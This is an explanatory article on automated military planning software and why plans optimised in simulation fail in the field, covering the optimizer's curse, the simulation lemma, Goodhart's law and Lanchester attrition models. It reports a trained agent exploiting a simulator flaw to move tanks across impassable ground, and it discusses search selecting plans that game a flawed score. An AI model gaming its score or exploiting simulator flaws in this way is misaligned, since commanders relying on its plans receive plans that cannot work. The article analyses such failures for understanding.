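# Automated military planning: how plans fail when simulations differ from real operations

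## How planning software uses simulations, and where a plan can go wrong

Automated military planning is the use of software to propose, compare or rank plans for military operations. The software is usually part of a decision-support system, which gathers data and offers information or recommendations to a commander, who decides. Because armies fight few real battles and cannot repeat any of them, developers build, tune and test much of the software in simulations. These are computer models that use rules and data to calculate how a military action would unfold. A plan that scores well in a simulation may still fail in the field, either because the assigned forces cannot carry it out or because carrying it out serves the wrong goal.

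### What a planning staff does

The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a US Army handbook for junior leaders, describes the set procedure a commander's staff follows to plan. The staff receives a mission, analyses it and develops several courses of action, which are candidate plans stating which forces do what, where, when and in what order. The staff then analyses each course of action and compares the results. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes orders for the subordinate units.

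All of this depends on the purpose, which is why the commander wants the operation carried out. If the task is to seize a bridge, the purpose might be to let the following division cross the river tomorrow. A staff that knows this will not choose an attack that wrecks the bridge in order to capture it.

*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes planning in a US Army division, whose staff must coordinate some 12,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 weapons. The commander typically supplies at least three courses of action, each as a map sketch with a short written statement. Three or four officers then spend two to eight hours working out the details. They break each course of action into hundreds of supporting tasks, assign units, pick routes, estimate losses and supplies, and consider how the enemy might respond. They record the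 result in a synchronisation matrix, a table with time periods across the top and types of activity, such as manoeuvre, intelligence and supply, down the side.

The staff draws up the matrix to find out whether the plan is feasible, how it would fare against a particular enemy plan, and at which points units must act together. Although the matrix is laid out like a timetable, the staff does not expect the battle to follow it. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper on large-scale combat operations, quotes the Army's planning manual as saying that a good plan helps a force act well when something unforeseen happens, whether or not events follow the plan.

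Harrell also reports that observers at the Army's Warfighter exercises typically see division staffs go straight from developing a course of action to choosing targets, without analyzing the course of action first. That analysis is how a staff would discover that a plan cannot work, and planning software is meant to do it in seconds. If a staff would otherwise skip the analysis, an imperfect simulation may be the only test the plan gets.

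### Where software enters

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of an AI decision-support system. Such a system takes in and organises many kinds of data, produces information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps in carrying out a decision, shares one body of knowledge among headquarters, and exchanges data directly with older systems. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which speeds up the selection and processing of targets. Drafting whole courses of action is a more ambitious task, and the US Air Force has compared software with human staffs on it in a series of trials called DASH. Such software may be an optimiser, a trained agent or a language model.

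An optimiser starts with a list of tasks, forces and limits, and a formula for scoring plans. It repeatedly changes the plan, recalculates the score and keeps the better versions. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) mentions a wargaming aid of this type by Schwartz and colleagues. The aid took an existing course of action and looked for better start times for its tasks. The user set which tasks it could move and how far.

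The Army's CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool) did a related job using rules instead of searching for the highest score. An officer entered between 2 and 20 high-level tasks, and the program expanded them in batches of 10 to 20 activities. For each batch, it assigned units and times, found routes across a network of passable terrain, and estimated losses and the use of fuel and ammunition. It added a likely enemy reaction and a friendly counteraction but no further moves, because Kott and colleagues found that longer exchanges made plans more detailed but not more useful. The officer had a plan of up to 500 actions after about 20 seconds. If the plan broke a limit, for example because a unit could not arrive in time, CADET highlighted the conflict but did not fix it. Officers often knew a way around these conflicts or chose to accept the risk.

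A trained agent acquires its behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Goecks and colleagues, at the US Army's research laboratory, trained one to command a brigade-sized attack in a modified version of the computer game *StarCraft II*. The agent gained 10 points when its force crossed a desert riverbed and for each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 points when its force retreated across the riverbed and for each unit it lost. It needed more than 40 million training steps to produce satisfactory results. No army could supply that much practice with real troops, so such an agent learns all its behaviour in simulation.

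A language model writes a plan in response to a written request, using patterns learned from its training text. It doesn't need a simulation, though staff can run its plans through one afterwards. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the US Army and private companies have experimented for several years with generative AI, which includes language models, in planning events and command exercises. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can state false information confidently and make up justifications for it.

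### From JFACC to present tools

Today's tools follow some thirty years of earlier efforts. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, restarted its JFACC (Joint Force Air Component Commander) programme in the winter of 1998 to apply control theory, the mathematics of automatic regulators, to military command. McCorry and Morse explain in *Bringing Control Theory to C2* that the research teams tested their controllers on a simulated "plant", the engineers' word for the thing under control, because they had no access to a real one. CADET, which the Army funded from 1996, turned an officer's sketch into a detailed plan for ground forces. DARPA's RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) predicted an enemy's moves in a city battle over the next 30 minutes and recommended responses. Ownby and Kott (2006) report in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* that in 2005 experiments,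 commanders scored higher with RAID than with a four-person staff in 11 of 18 paired games. *Beyond Chess*, from USC Information Sciences Institute, describes another DARPA programme, Deep Green, which sought to help commanders anticipate enemy moves. Goecks and colleagues write that JFACC, CADET, RAID and similar tools worked well once programmers had defined the problem precisely, but that every new weapon or tactic required long and expensive manual work to rebuild the definition and retune the program.

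Goecks and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning in the hope that software would learn the problem from experience. This shifts some of the manual work to building the simulation but doesn't eliminate it. To represent a brigade in *StarCraft II*, the researchers had to redraw the map and edit each unit's range, speed, damage and durability, estimating the last two. Someone would still have to add a new weapon to the simulation before any agent could learn to use it.

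### Simulations, wargames and tabletop exercises

In a simulation, rules and data determine everything that happens, and a computer can run the same battle thousands of times. In a wargame, people make decisions for opposing sides, and judges or models determine the results of those decisions, a step called adjudication. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario while a facilitator introduces events. It may have no opposing player and no formal adjudication.

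These categories overlap in practice. The RAID experiments, for example, combined a wargame with a simulation. Five experienced wargamers commanded the insurgents and a human commander led the American side, while the simulation calculated who could see whom and used probability tables to determine casualties. Army planners also use "wargaming" to mean a staff's analysis of a course of action, in which the same few officers imagine both sides. That analysis lacks the independent opponent that makes a wargame informative.

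Thousands of simulated runs give a precise average for the modelled battle, but that precision does not show that the model resembles a real battle. Validation checks how well a model matches the real world for a stated use. A wargame adds an opponent who can surprise the planner, but it can be repeated only a few times, and the result depends on who played and who judged. A tabletop exercise can reveal a forgotten dependency, such as who supplies the fuel, but it does not measure outcomes.

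### Two kinds of bad plan and seven sources of failure

A plan is non-executable if the assigned forces cannot carry it out under the conditions they meet. For example, if a plan sends a tank company over a bridge that can bear trucks but not tanks, the company will have to stop at the river, however high the plan's score.

A misdirected plan can be carried out but does not serve the commander's purpose. Suppose the commander wants to keep a bridge open, but the software scores plans by enemy losses. The best-scoring plan sends the bridge's defenders to chase a retreating battalion. They catch it, but a raiding party blows up the bridge while they are away.

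Chance can also defeat a sound plan, so a single lost battle is weak evidence of either fault.

| Source of failure | What is wrong | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing constraint | The simulation leaves out a limit that real forces face | Bridges have no weight limit | Non-executable plan |
| A wrong value or equation for combat effects | Simulated losses, ranges or hit rates differ from real ones | A missile hits 80% of the time in the simulation and 40% in the field | Non-executable plan, with a force too weak for its task |
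| Simulator exploitation | The software gets a high score through an error or gap in the simulation that has no counterpart in reality | Tanks drive across impassable ground | Non-executable plan |
| An opponent who does not act as simulated | The real enemy has other aims, habits or options | The enemy leaves the bridge alone and attacks the supply column | Either |
| A measure of success that differs from the commander's purpose | The score rewards something other than what the commander wants | Points for enemy losses, when the aim is to keep a bridge open | Misdirected plan |
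| Conditions outside those trained on | The software meets terrain, weather, weapons or tactics absent from its training | An agent trained on desert battles plans for a forest in winter | Either |
| Out-of-date input data | The description of the situation was once right and no longer is | An enemy battalion has moved since the last report | Either |

Simulator exploitation requires a flaw in the simulation and a search thorough enough to find it. In experiments by Goecks and colleagues, an early agent found a flaw that let armoured units cross ground marked as impassable. They add that such behaviour often goes unnoticed until someone studies the trained agent. The same flaw would have done little harm to a staff using the simulation to check its own plan, since few officers would have thought of sending tanks across that ground.

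Four faults underlie the entries in the table: a wrong parameter, model misspecification, distribution shift and stale data. They can look alike in a failed operation, but each needs a different fix.

A classic model of combat losses, by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, separates a wrong parameter from model misspecification. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red fighters. Each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number firing at it:

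dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

The parameters b and r are the rates at which one Blue fighter and one Red fighter, respectively, put opponents out of action. The quantity bB² − rR² therefore stays constant throughout the fight. Suppose 100 Blue fighters meet 80 Red and the planner assumes b and r are equal. Blue then wins with 60 left, because 100² − 80² = 60². If r is actually 1.6 times b, Red wins with about 12 left. Measuring the rates better would correct this error, but they are often hard to measure. CADET's developers calibrated its loss formula against military professionals' estimates, which are judgements rather than measurements.

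Now let b and r really be equal, but put a narrow bridge between the two sides, so Blue's 100 fighters can attack only in two groups of 50, one after the other. Red beats the first group and has about 62 of its 80 fighters left, then beats the second and has about 37. The calculation for 100 against 80 still predicts a Blue victory because it assumes everyone can fire at once. This is model misspecification, meaning the form of the model leaves out or misstates something real, so no choice of numbers makes it correct. An analyst could lower b until the equations reproduced this defeat, but the same value would then be wrong on open ground. Fixing the error requires changing the model, in this case by adding the bridge.

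Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Even if a simulation is accurate for every battle it covers, the plan may still fail when the real battle is of a different kind. Goecks and colleagues recommend that developers train systems on more varied terrain, forces and locations, though they call it an open question how much variety is enough. CSET advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which a unit may rely on such a system.

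Sound software can still plan for a situation that has passed if its data is stale. More training or a better combat model does not fix this. Someone has to supply newer reports and recheck the decisive ones before troops move. The 2005 RAID experiments avoided the problem by giving both sides complete and perfectly accurate information on the location, strength and movement of all forces, so the 11 wins in 18 games came under conditions that no real headquarters has. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the data for planning air missions and ammunition resupply sits in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats. They consider access to this data a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

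The model of the opponent is harder to correct than any of these. CSET distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. A modeller can test a missile's range on a firing ground, but has no comparable test for what an enemy commander will decide next month. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that if CADET's rules produce a reaction that an intelligent enemy would avoid, a large part of the resulting plan is wrong.

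DARPA's managers knew about many of these problems by 2000. McCorry and Morse asked the JFACC teams to look for conditions in which their controllers broke down, and suggested missing data, unexpected enemy actions, changed loss rates and mismatches between the controller's model and the plant. In the early experiments, however, each team could specify how its own simulated plant behaved. This was a sensible way to debug an algorithm, but it postponed the question of how the controller would perform under wartime conditions that nobody had specified.

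Human over-reliance is not in the table because it lets through errors already in the simulation, the data or the score, rather than creating them. CSET treats automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as a separate problem of the people and organisations that use the software. This bias can develop quickly. Officers using CADET could step through the expansion of a plan about ten tasks at a time and intervene wherever they disagreed. They typically did so only a few times before they trusted the program enough to let it expand the whole plan at once.

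## Theory: why searching for the best plan in an imperfect model magnifies its errors

Statisticians and computer scientists have proved several results about searching an imperfect model for the best option. These results hold for any model that meets their assumptions, whether it describes a battle or an oil field, so each result's relevance to military plans depends on its assumptions. An example with two plans and one wrong number shows the basic problem.

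### A plan that needs resupply within three hours

Suppose that in a simulation, resupplying a forward unit always takes two hours. Plan A scores 90, but it is worth nothing if resupply takes more than three hours, because the unit runs out of ammunition during its attack. Plan B scores 80 and still works if resupply takes six hours. In the field, there is a 70% chance that resupply takes two hours and a 30% chance that it takes between three and six.

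Plan A is therefore worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 0 = 63 on average, and plan B is worth 80. The simulation still ranks A first, and more runs would not change that, because late resupply never happens in it.

Replacing the two hours with the true average would not help either. If late deliveries take 4.5 hours on average, the average over all deliveries is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 2.75 hours, which is still under three hours, so A still scores 90. The simulation can reveal plan A's weakness only if it represents the spread of delivery times. A rough estimate would be enough, since B is better whenever the chance of late resupply is above about 11%.

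Plan B has slack, meaning time or resources that it does not need if everything goes well. In this simulation, slack lowers the plan's score by 10 points and adds no points in return. Software that searches for the highest score will remove any slack that is never needed in the simulation.

### The optimizer's curse

The resupply figure was wrong in a known direction, but a search can produce inflated scores even when the scoring is correct on average, as the decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They assume each option has a true value, which an unlimited analysis would find, and an estimate that differs from it by some error. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that the error for any single option averages zero. But the decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate is too high on average.

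Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the chosen plan and b the plan that is truly best. The planner chose c, so c's score is at least as high as b's. Because b is the best plan, c's true value is no higher than b's. The overestimate for c (its score minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as the overestimate for b. The overestimate for b averages zero, since b is the same plan whatever the errors are. The overestimate for c must then average at least zero, and more than zero whenever errors can put the wrong plan first.

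The size of the effect depends on the number of plans. Suppose that all plans are equally good and that their scoring errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same standard deviation (spread).

| Number of plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

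Smith and Winkler calculated the figures up to 10. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the average gap between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws as 5.015, and the figure for 100 is half of that. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the best-scoring of 10 plans looks about 15 points better than it is, and the best of 100 about 25 points better.

The planner overestimates its chosen plan most when the candidates are equally good. When one plan is clearly better than the rest, the planner usually picks it, and its score is nearly unbiased. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three plans whose true values are evenly spaced. With gaps of one standard deviation, the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time and overestimates its chosen plan by 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as the original paper reported. With gaps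 of three standard deviations, the overestimate falls to 0.07.

The errors also have to be independent. Suppose each plan's error has a part that all plans share and a part of its own. The shared part adds the same number to every score, which leaves their order unchanged, so the search can select only on the part that differs between plans. A simulation that makes every attack look 20 points better than it is would still rank the attacks correctly, but it would mislead a commander who was deciding whether to attack at all.

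An error in one input isn't necessarily shared in this sense. The two-hour resupply time applied to both plans in the example, but it inflated plan A's score by 27 points and plan B's by none. If a simulation overstates the speed of tanks, the plan with the longest tank march gains the most. A search will therefore tend to favour plans that depend heavily on whatever the simulation gets wrong.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and not in itself a bad decision. If all the scores are equally uncertain, the plan with the highest score is still the best bet, and a wider search still finds a better plan, though it overstates that plan's value by more. Suppose the true values of plans and the scoring errors both have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-scoring of 10 plans will then appear to be 21.8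 points above average but will really be 10.9 above. The best-scoring of 100 will appear to be 35.5 above but will really be about 17.7 above.

When some scores are less certain than others, the plan with the highest score may not be the best choice. Suppose experience suggests that plans of a certain type are worth 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A night river crossing scores 100, but there is little data on such crossings, and the error in the score has a standard deviation of 20. A road march scores 80, and its error has a standard deviation of only 5. Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with the prior expectation, giving less weight to less certain scores. By the standard formula, the crossing keeps a fifth of its lead over the average and falls to 68. The march keeps four-fifths of its lead and falls to 76, so it is the better choice. Ben-Haim objects that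 someone has to supply the prior probabilities. For a new kind of operation, there may be no record to take them from.

A second model can miss the errors in a plan that was chosen using the first. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) built an artificial data set about assigning refugees to cities, designed so that no method could beat random assignment. They then followed a common procedure, fitting a model to past data and using its predictions both to choose the assignments and to evaluate them. This produced estimated employment gains of about 60%, all of them spurious. They also constructed small examples in which large false gains remain even though the model is accurate on test data and a separate model, fitted to separate data, evaluates the assignments. Two models of the same type can share a bias, so the second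 may also overrate the options that the search selected because the first overrated them.

Bastani and colleagues recommend checking methods against real outcomes, such as those of past cases in which a random assignment matched the proposed one. One of the refugee-matching teams has since used this kind of check and established real gains, so a method can still be useful even if its evaluation was inflated. Armies cannot easily run such checks because they do not choose their battle plans at random.

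### How errors grow with the length of a plan

The optimizer's curse treats each score as a single number with a single error. A simulation builds the score step by step, so small errors can accumulate. The simulation lemma puts an upper limit on the accumulated error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma for a Markov decision process. This is a model in which the next situation depends only on the present situation, the action taken and chance. Reality and the simulation must have the same possible situations and actions, and each step must earn between 0 and 1 point. The simulation's expected points at any step are wrong by at most ε_R. Its probabilities for the next situation are wrong by at most ε_T,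 which is the sum of the differences over all possible next situations. If the same plan of H steps runs in both, its true expected total V and its simulated total V̂ satisfy

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H − 1)/4

For plans with no fixed end, the lemma uses a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes each later step count for less:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The last term contains a square, and the version for a fixed number of steps contains H(H − 1), because a longer plan has more steps at which the simulation can go wrong and more steps left to spoil each time. Suppose the points are correct and ε_T is 0.02, so at every step the simulation puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next situation. In a ten-step plan, a wrong situation after the first step can spoil the nine remaining steps, one after the second can spoil eight, and so on. The largest possible error is 1%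 of 9 + 8 + … + 1, or 0.45 points.

| Steps in the plan | Highest possible total | Largest error under the simulation lemma | Largest error under Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 200 | 200 | 199 | 113 |

The last column is lower because the original lemma counts some errors more than once, even though a simulated battle that has already departed from the real one cannot depart from it again. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the simulated and real probability distributions, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t after t steps. With the numbers above, the overlap is at least 60% after 50 steps.

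These figures are worst cases, not forecasts. Lobel and Parr use a model with two situations to show that an error can reach their limit for discounted plans. In one version of the model, the force stays in the good situation forever. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of falling permanently into a worthless one. A convoy that can be destroyed on the road resembles this case. But if a late convoy can catch up, the error shrinks again and the limit is far too pessimistic.

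The lemma's bound on the error for a single plan also limits how much worse a plan chosen in simulation can be than the plan that is best in reality. The simulated score can be too low for the best plan and too high for the chosen one, each by at most the largest possible error. The chosen plan can therefore be worse by at most twice that error, which is 21 points out of 50 for the 50-step plan in the table.

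To apply the bound, a planner needs to know ε_T, which is the largest error over every situation and action, including those nobody has observed. The 2022 survey calls this hard to assess in practice. It also gives a second version of the lemma, which uses the average error on the data used to build the model and adds a penalty for the difference between the new plan and the behaviour that produced the data. Military data comes largely from exercises in which units follow established doctrine. The more a plan departs from that doctrine, the less useful the data is for checking the simulation's predictions about it.

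### Many necessary conditions

Some plans succeed only if many things all go right. For example, a bridge must hold, a radio link must work and fuel must arrive. If 50 independent conditions each have a 98% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.98^50, or 36%. In a simulation that treats each condition as certain, the plan always works. To raise the real chance to 90%, each condition would have to hold 99.8% of the time.

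The plan's chance of success depends heavily on whether the conditions fail independently. If the same event causes all the failures, the conditions hold or fail together and the plan works 98% of the time. At the other extreme, each failure happens on a different occasion, so exactly one condition fails every time and the plan never works. Real operations usually lie between these extremes, with some common causes such as weather. Suppose a storm comes 5% of the time and cuts the reliability of every condition to 70%, while in clear weather each holds 99.5% of the time. Each condition still holds about 98% of the time overall, but all 50 hold together about 74% of the time.

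The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs the plan when a condition fails, but a commander who loses a radio link can send a messenger. If every condition has one independent backup that is just as reliable, the chance of any one condition failing drops from 2% to 0.04%, and the whole plan works 98% of the time instead of 36%. The backup has to be independent because a second radio does not help if the enemy is jamming both.

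If all 500 actions in one of CADET's largest plans were necessary and independent, the plan would fail about 39% of the time even if each action were 99.9% reliable. Few plans are that brittle, because most actions are not strictly necessary. However, backups are a form of slack. If the first radio always works in the simulation, a vehicle carrying a second one adds nothing to the simulated plan, so an optimiser will assign that vehicle to another task.

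### Underspecification

In principle, a developer can find a fault such as the fixed resupply time by testing the simulation against data, but the test will miss it if the data contains no late deliveries. A model with a fixed two-hour resupply and a model with occasional long delays would then fit the data equally well, but searching them for the best plan would produce different plans.

This is a case of underspecification, a term from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2020). A procedure for training and checking a model is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on the test data. D'Amour and colleagues found, in examples from image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and genetics, that such models can behave very differently in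 use, though developers often treat them as interchangeable. They distinguish this problem from failures caused by a structural mismatch between training conditions and conditions of use. In an underspecified procedure, a good model may be among the candidates, but the test results give no reason to choose it over the others.

The 2020 version includes an epidemic simulation in which several settings fit the early data identically but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. A textbook epidemic model shows how this can happen. In one setting, each infected person infects 0.3 others a day and 20% of the infected recover each day. In another, each infects 0.15 others and 5% recover. The number of infected people at first grows by 10% a day in both, so early data can't be used to tell them apart. At the peak, about 6% of the population is infected at once in the first setting and about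 30% in the second. A combat model tuned to the first two days of a battle has the same problem if ammunition doesn't run short until the fifth day.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) describes a case closer to planning. Vafa and colleagues trained three models on different kinds of route to give turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The models gave valid routes 99%, 96% and 99% of the time. The researchers then replaced 10% of each model's turns with random legal turns, as if the driver had met roadworks. The first two models' success rates fell to 8% and 3%, while the third's was 100%. This shows how little an ordinary test may reveal about a model's behaviour after a disruption, although it is not underspecification in the strict sense because the models had different training data.

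Even the model that handled these detours failed more often as they became more frequent, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had not learned the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the model's internal workings and found an accurate street map, but the model tended to lose track of its position when it had made many turns and was still far from its goal, a combination that was very rare in its training data. If they are right, correcting the map would not fix these failures.

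One response is to keep several equally good models and check where they disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that in medicine, groups of models that decline to answer when they disagree are more accurate. Planners can likewise choose plans that work well under several models.

### An opponent who responds to the plan

The results so far treat the conditions of the battle as fixed. The chance of a late delivery is 30% whichever plan the commander picks, and in the simulation lemma the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of success. This is reasonable for weather and mechanical breakdowns, but an enemy can see what the plan relies on and act against it.

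Suppose a convoy can take a northern or a southern road and gets through unless the enemy ambushes the road it takes. According to past records, the enemy ambushed the northern road on 20% of days and the southern road on the other 80%. A planner who treats these figures as fixed sends every convoy north and expects 80% to arrive. The figures accurately describe the past, but sending every convoy north gives the enemy a reason to move its ambush there, and once it does, none arrive. If the convoys instead choose a road at random each day with equal probability, half of them get through on average, whichever road the enemy ambushes.

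An intelligent enemy also invalidates the calculation for independent conditions. Each of 50 conditions may fail by accident only 2% of the time, but the enemy needs to break just one and can choose the easiest. Likewise, the 30% chance of late resupply could rise to near 100% once the enemy works out that a delay would make plan A fail.

Searching against a simulated opponent helps to the extent that the opponent resembles the real one. In *AI and Wargaming*, a study for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) write that software trained against a narrow set of opponents tends to overfit, learning to beat those opponents while remaining easy for others to exploit. Developers often get around a shortage of opponents through self-play, where the software plays copies of itself. This suits chess, where both sides have the same pieces and aim. Goodman and colleagues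 note that it works less well in wargames, where the two sides usually differ in forces, starting positions and goals, so a policy learned for Blue is a poor guide to what Red would do.

### Goodhart's law

All the errors above are errors in predicting what will happen. A score can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. This happens because a measure usually tracks the real purpose only over the range of behaviour observed so far, and strong optimisation goes outside that range.

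In the earlier example, the commander wants to keep a bridge open, but the software scores plans by enemy losses. There are ten companies to assign, and each one that pursues the retreating enemy adds 10 points to the plan's score. If none pursue, the bridge has a 60% chance of staying open, because the enemy can regroup and attack it. If four pursue, the chance rises to 80%. Beyond four, too few companies are left to guard the bridge, and if all ten pursue, the chance falls to 20%.

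A staff that compares sending no companies, two or four will find that the score and the safety of the bridge rise together, and may reasonably conclude that enemy losses are a good measure. Software that searches every option will send all ten companies, because that plan scores highest, even though it has the worst result. This can happen even if the simulation predicts enemy losses perfectly, so a more accurate simulation would not help. That distinguishes Goodhart's law from the optimizer's curse.

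Goodman and colleagues describe similar problems in wargames. Many wargames combine several aims, such as taking ground and limiting casualties, into one victory-point score, and software can behave implausibly if the aims are badly weighted. Human players may also gamble everything on victory near the end of a game, which would leave a real force exposed the next day. Goodman and colleagues consider software especially prone to this because it optimizes only the score. They suggest that, instead of combining the aims into one score, software could return several plans that are each best in a different respect, such as few casualties or heavy enemy losses, and the commander would have to weigh them.

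### What search adds to an imperfect model

Officers also plan with an imperfect model, since their mental picture of the battle omits some things and gets others wrong. They compare courses of action and pick the one that looks best, so the optimizer's curse applies to them too. If they choose among three equally good plans, the one they pick will look, on average, 0.85 standard deviations better than it is.

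The objection is valid but limited. Under the bell-curve assumption, the overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans searched, from 0.85 standard deviations for three plans to 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. If the errors in officers' judgements have a standard deviation of 20 points and those in a simulation's scores have one of 4, the plan the officers rate best of three will fall 17 points short of their estimate. The plan that scores best of 10,000 in the simulation will fall about 15 points short of its score, and it may well be a better plan. A large search in a good model can therefore give better results than a small search in a poor one.

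The comparison changes if the simulation has rare, large flaws. Suppose one possible plan in 1,000 exploits a gap in the simulation's rules and therefore scores higher than every plan that doesn't. A staff that tests three plans has a 0.3% chance of including such a plan. Software that tests 10,000 is almost certain to include at least one, and will then rank it first. The simulation's average error hardly matters in this case, because the search selects the plan that exploits the flaw. Trained agents have exploited flaws in simulators in the same way.

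Officers also bring knowledge that the simulation lacks. When a staff draws up a plan and then runs it through a simulation, a bad plan has to get past both the officers' judgment and the simulation, which have different faults. When software generates the plan by maximising the simulation's score, the simulation is the only check. A human review afterwards can restore the second check if the reviewer understands the plan and has time to question it. This review is harder than reviewing a staff's own plan, because any unfamiliar features of an optimised plan may be there for a good reason or may exploit a flaw in the simulation.

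Finally, every headquarters that uses the same planning software inherits its mistakes, whereas mistakes vary when each staff makes its own plans. An enemy who finds a weakness in one of the software's plans may be able to exploit it in many others.

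## Tests of combat models against recorded battles

How far a search can mislead a planner depends on how wrong the simulation is. Researchers have tried to measure the error in combat simulations by comparing models with records of past battles. Most of these comparisons concern attrition, the rate at which each side loses soldiers and equipment.

### Lanchester's equations

Many simulations calculate attrition with equations that Frederick Lanchester published in 1914. According to the Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that compiles data on past battles, US analysts built the equations into models of land warfare in the 1950s and 1960s, although Lanchester had meant them for aerial combat and did not think they applied on the ground. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes them as still prevalent in combat simulation research and notes that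 researchers have applied them to the war in Ukraine.

Dividing the equation for Blue's losses, dB/dt = −rR, by the one for Red's, dR/dt = −bB, removes time and gives dB/dR = rR/(bB), or bB dB = rR dR. Integrating from the start of the battle, when the numbers are B₀ and R₀, gives

b(B₀² − B²) = r(R₀² − R²)

Under the square law, a side's strength is the effectiveness of one soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also takes longer to destroy.

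With ten times the numbers in the earlier example, 1,000 Blue soldiers beat 800 equally effective Red soldiers and have 600 left. If each Red soldier is in fact 1.6 times as effective as a Blue soldier, Red's strength is 1.6 × 800² = 1,024,000 against Blue's 1,000,000, and Red wins with about 120 left. At 1.5 times, Blue would still win, with 200 left. When the sides are this closely matched, a 7% error in Red's effectiveness is enough to change the predicted winner.

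Different assumptions about combat lead to different laws. *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson, 1989) lists the assumptions behind the square law: all soldiers are in range of the enemy from the start, they switch to a new target as soon as one falls, they spread their fire evenly, and their effectiveness never changes. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay add that in real battles soldiers waste fire on targets already destroyed, and the losing side seldom fights to the last soldier.

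| Law | What Blue's loss rate depends on | 1,000 Blue against 800 equally effective Red |
|---|---|---|
| Square (aimed fire) | The number of Red soldiers | Blue has 600 left |
| Linear (fire into an area, without seeing targets) | The number of Red soldiers times the number of Blue | Blue has 200 left |
| Logarithmic | The number of Blue soldiers only | Both sides shrink, and Blue keeps its 5-to-4 lead |
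| Constant casualties | Nothing, since the loss per day is fixed | Blue has 200 left |

### Fitting the equations to battles

The square law's best-known success is its fit to the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. In 1954, J. H. Engel used the law to calculate American losses and found a reasonable match with the daily records. Johnson objects that Engel estimated the effectiveness rates from the same data he used to test the law. Other laws fit the battle too. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a re-analysis in which the square law accounted for 99% of the variation in the data, the logarithmic law for 94% and the linear law for 90%. Force totals change gradually, so many different curves can fit them closely.

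In *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, Hartley and Helmbold (1995) tested the models against data from the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. They used linear regression and two statistical criteria that penalise a model for each extra parameter. A single square-law battle with constant effectiveness did not fit the data. Three square-law battles, with a new one starting every six or seven days, did fit, but three battles with constant casualties fitted just as well. Hartley and Helmbold concluded that the campaign neither proved nor disproved the square law and that settling the question would require data on more battles.

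Those two explanations would lead a planner to different decisions. Under the square law, sending another thousand soldiers raises the enemy's losses and speeds up the victory. Under constant casualties, the enemy loses the same number each day however many soldiers arrive.

The Dupuy Institute has built two large databases with daily records of both sides, one for the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944–45 and one for the battle of Kursk in 1943. The Institute reports that Lanchester's equations failed when researchers tested them on both. For Kursk, *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* cites studies by Turkes and Lucas that found the basic laws inadequate, even after attempts to divide the battle into phases and weight each kind of force differently.

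In *Combat Models and Historical Data*, Weiss (1966) compared many battles of the US Civil War and found limited support for Lanchester-type equations. Johnson reports that in small battles, the side with more soldiers tended to suffer relatively fewer casualties, as the square law predicts. In battles with more than 15,000 troops on both sides, the larger side tended to suffer relatively more, and each side's losses were roughly proportional to its own size.

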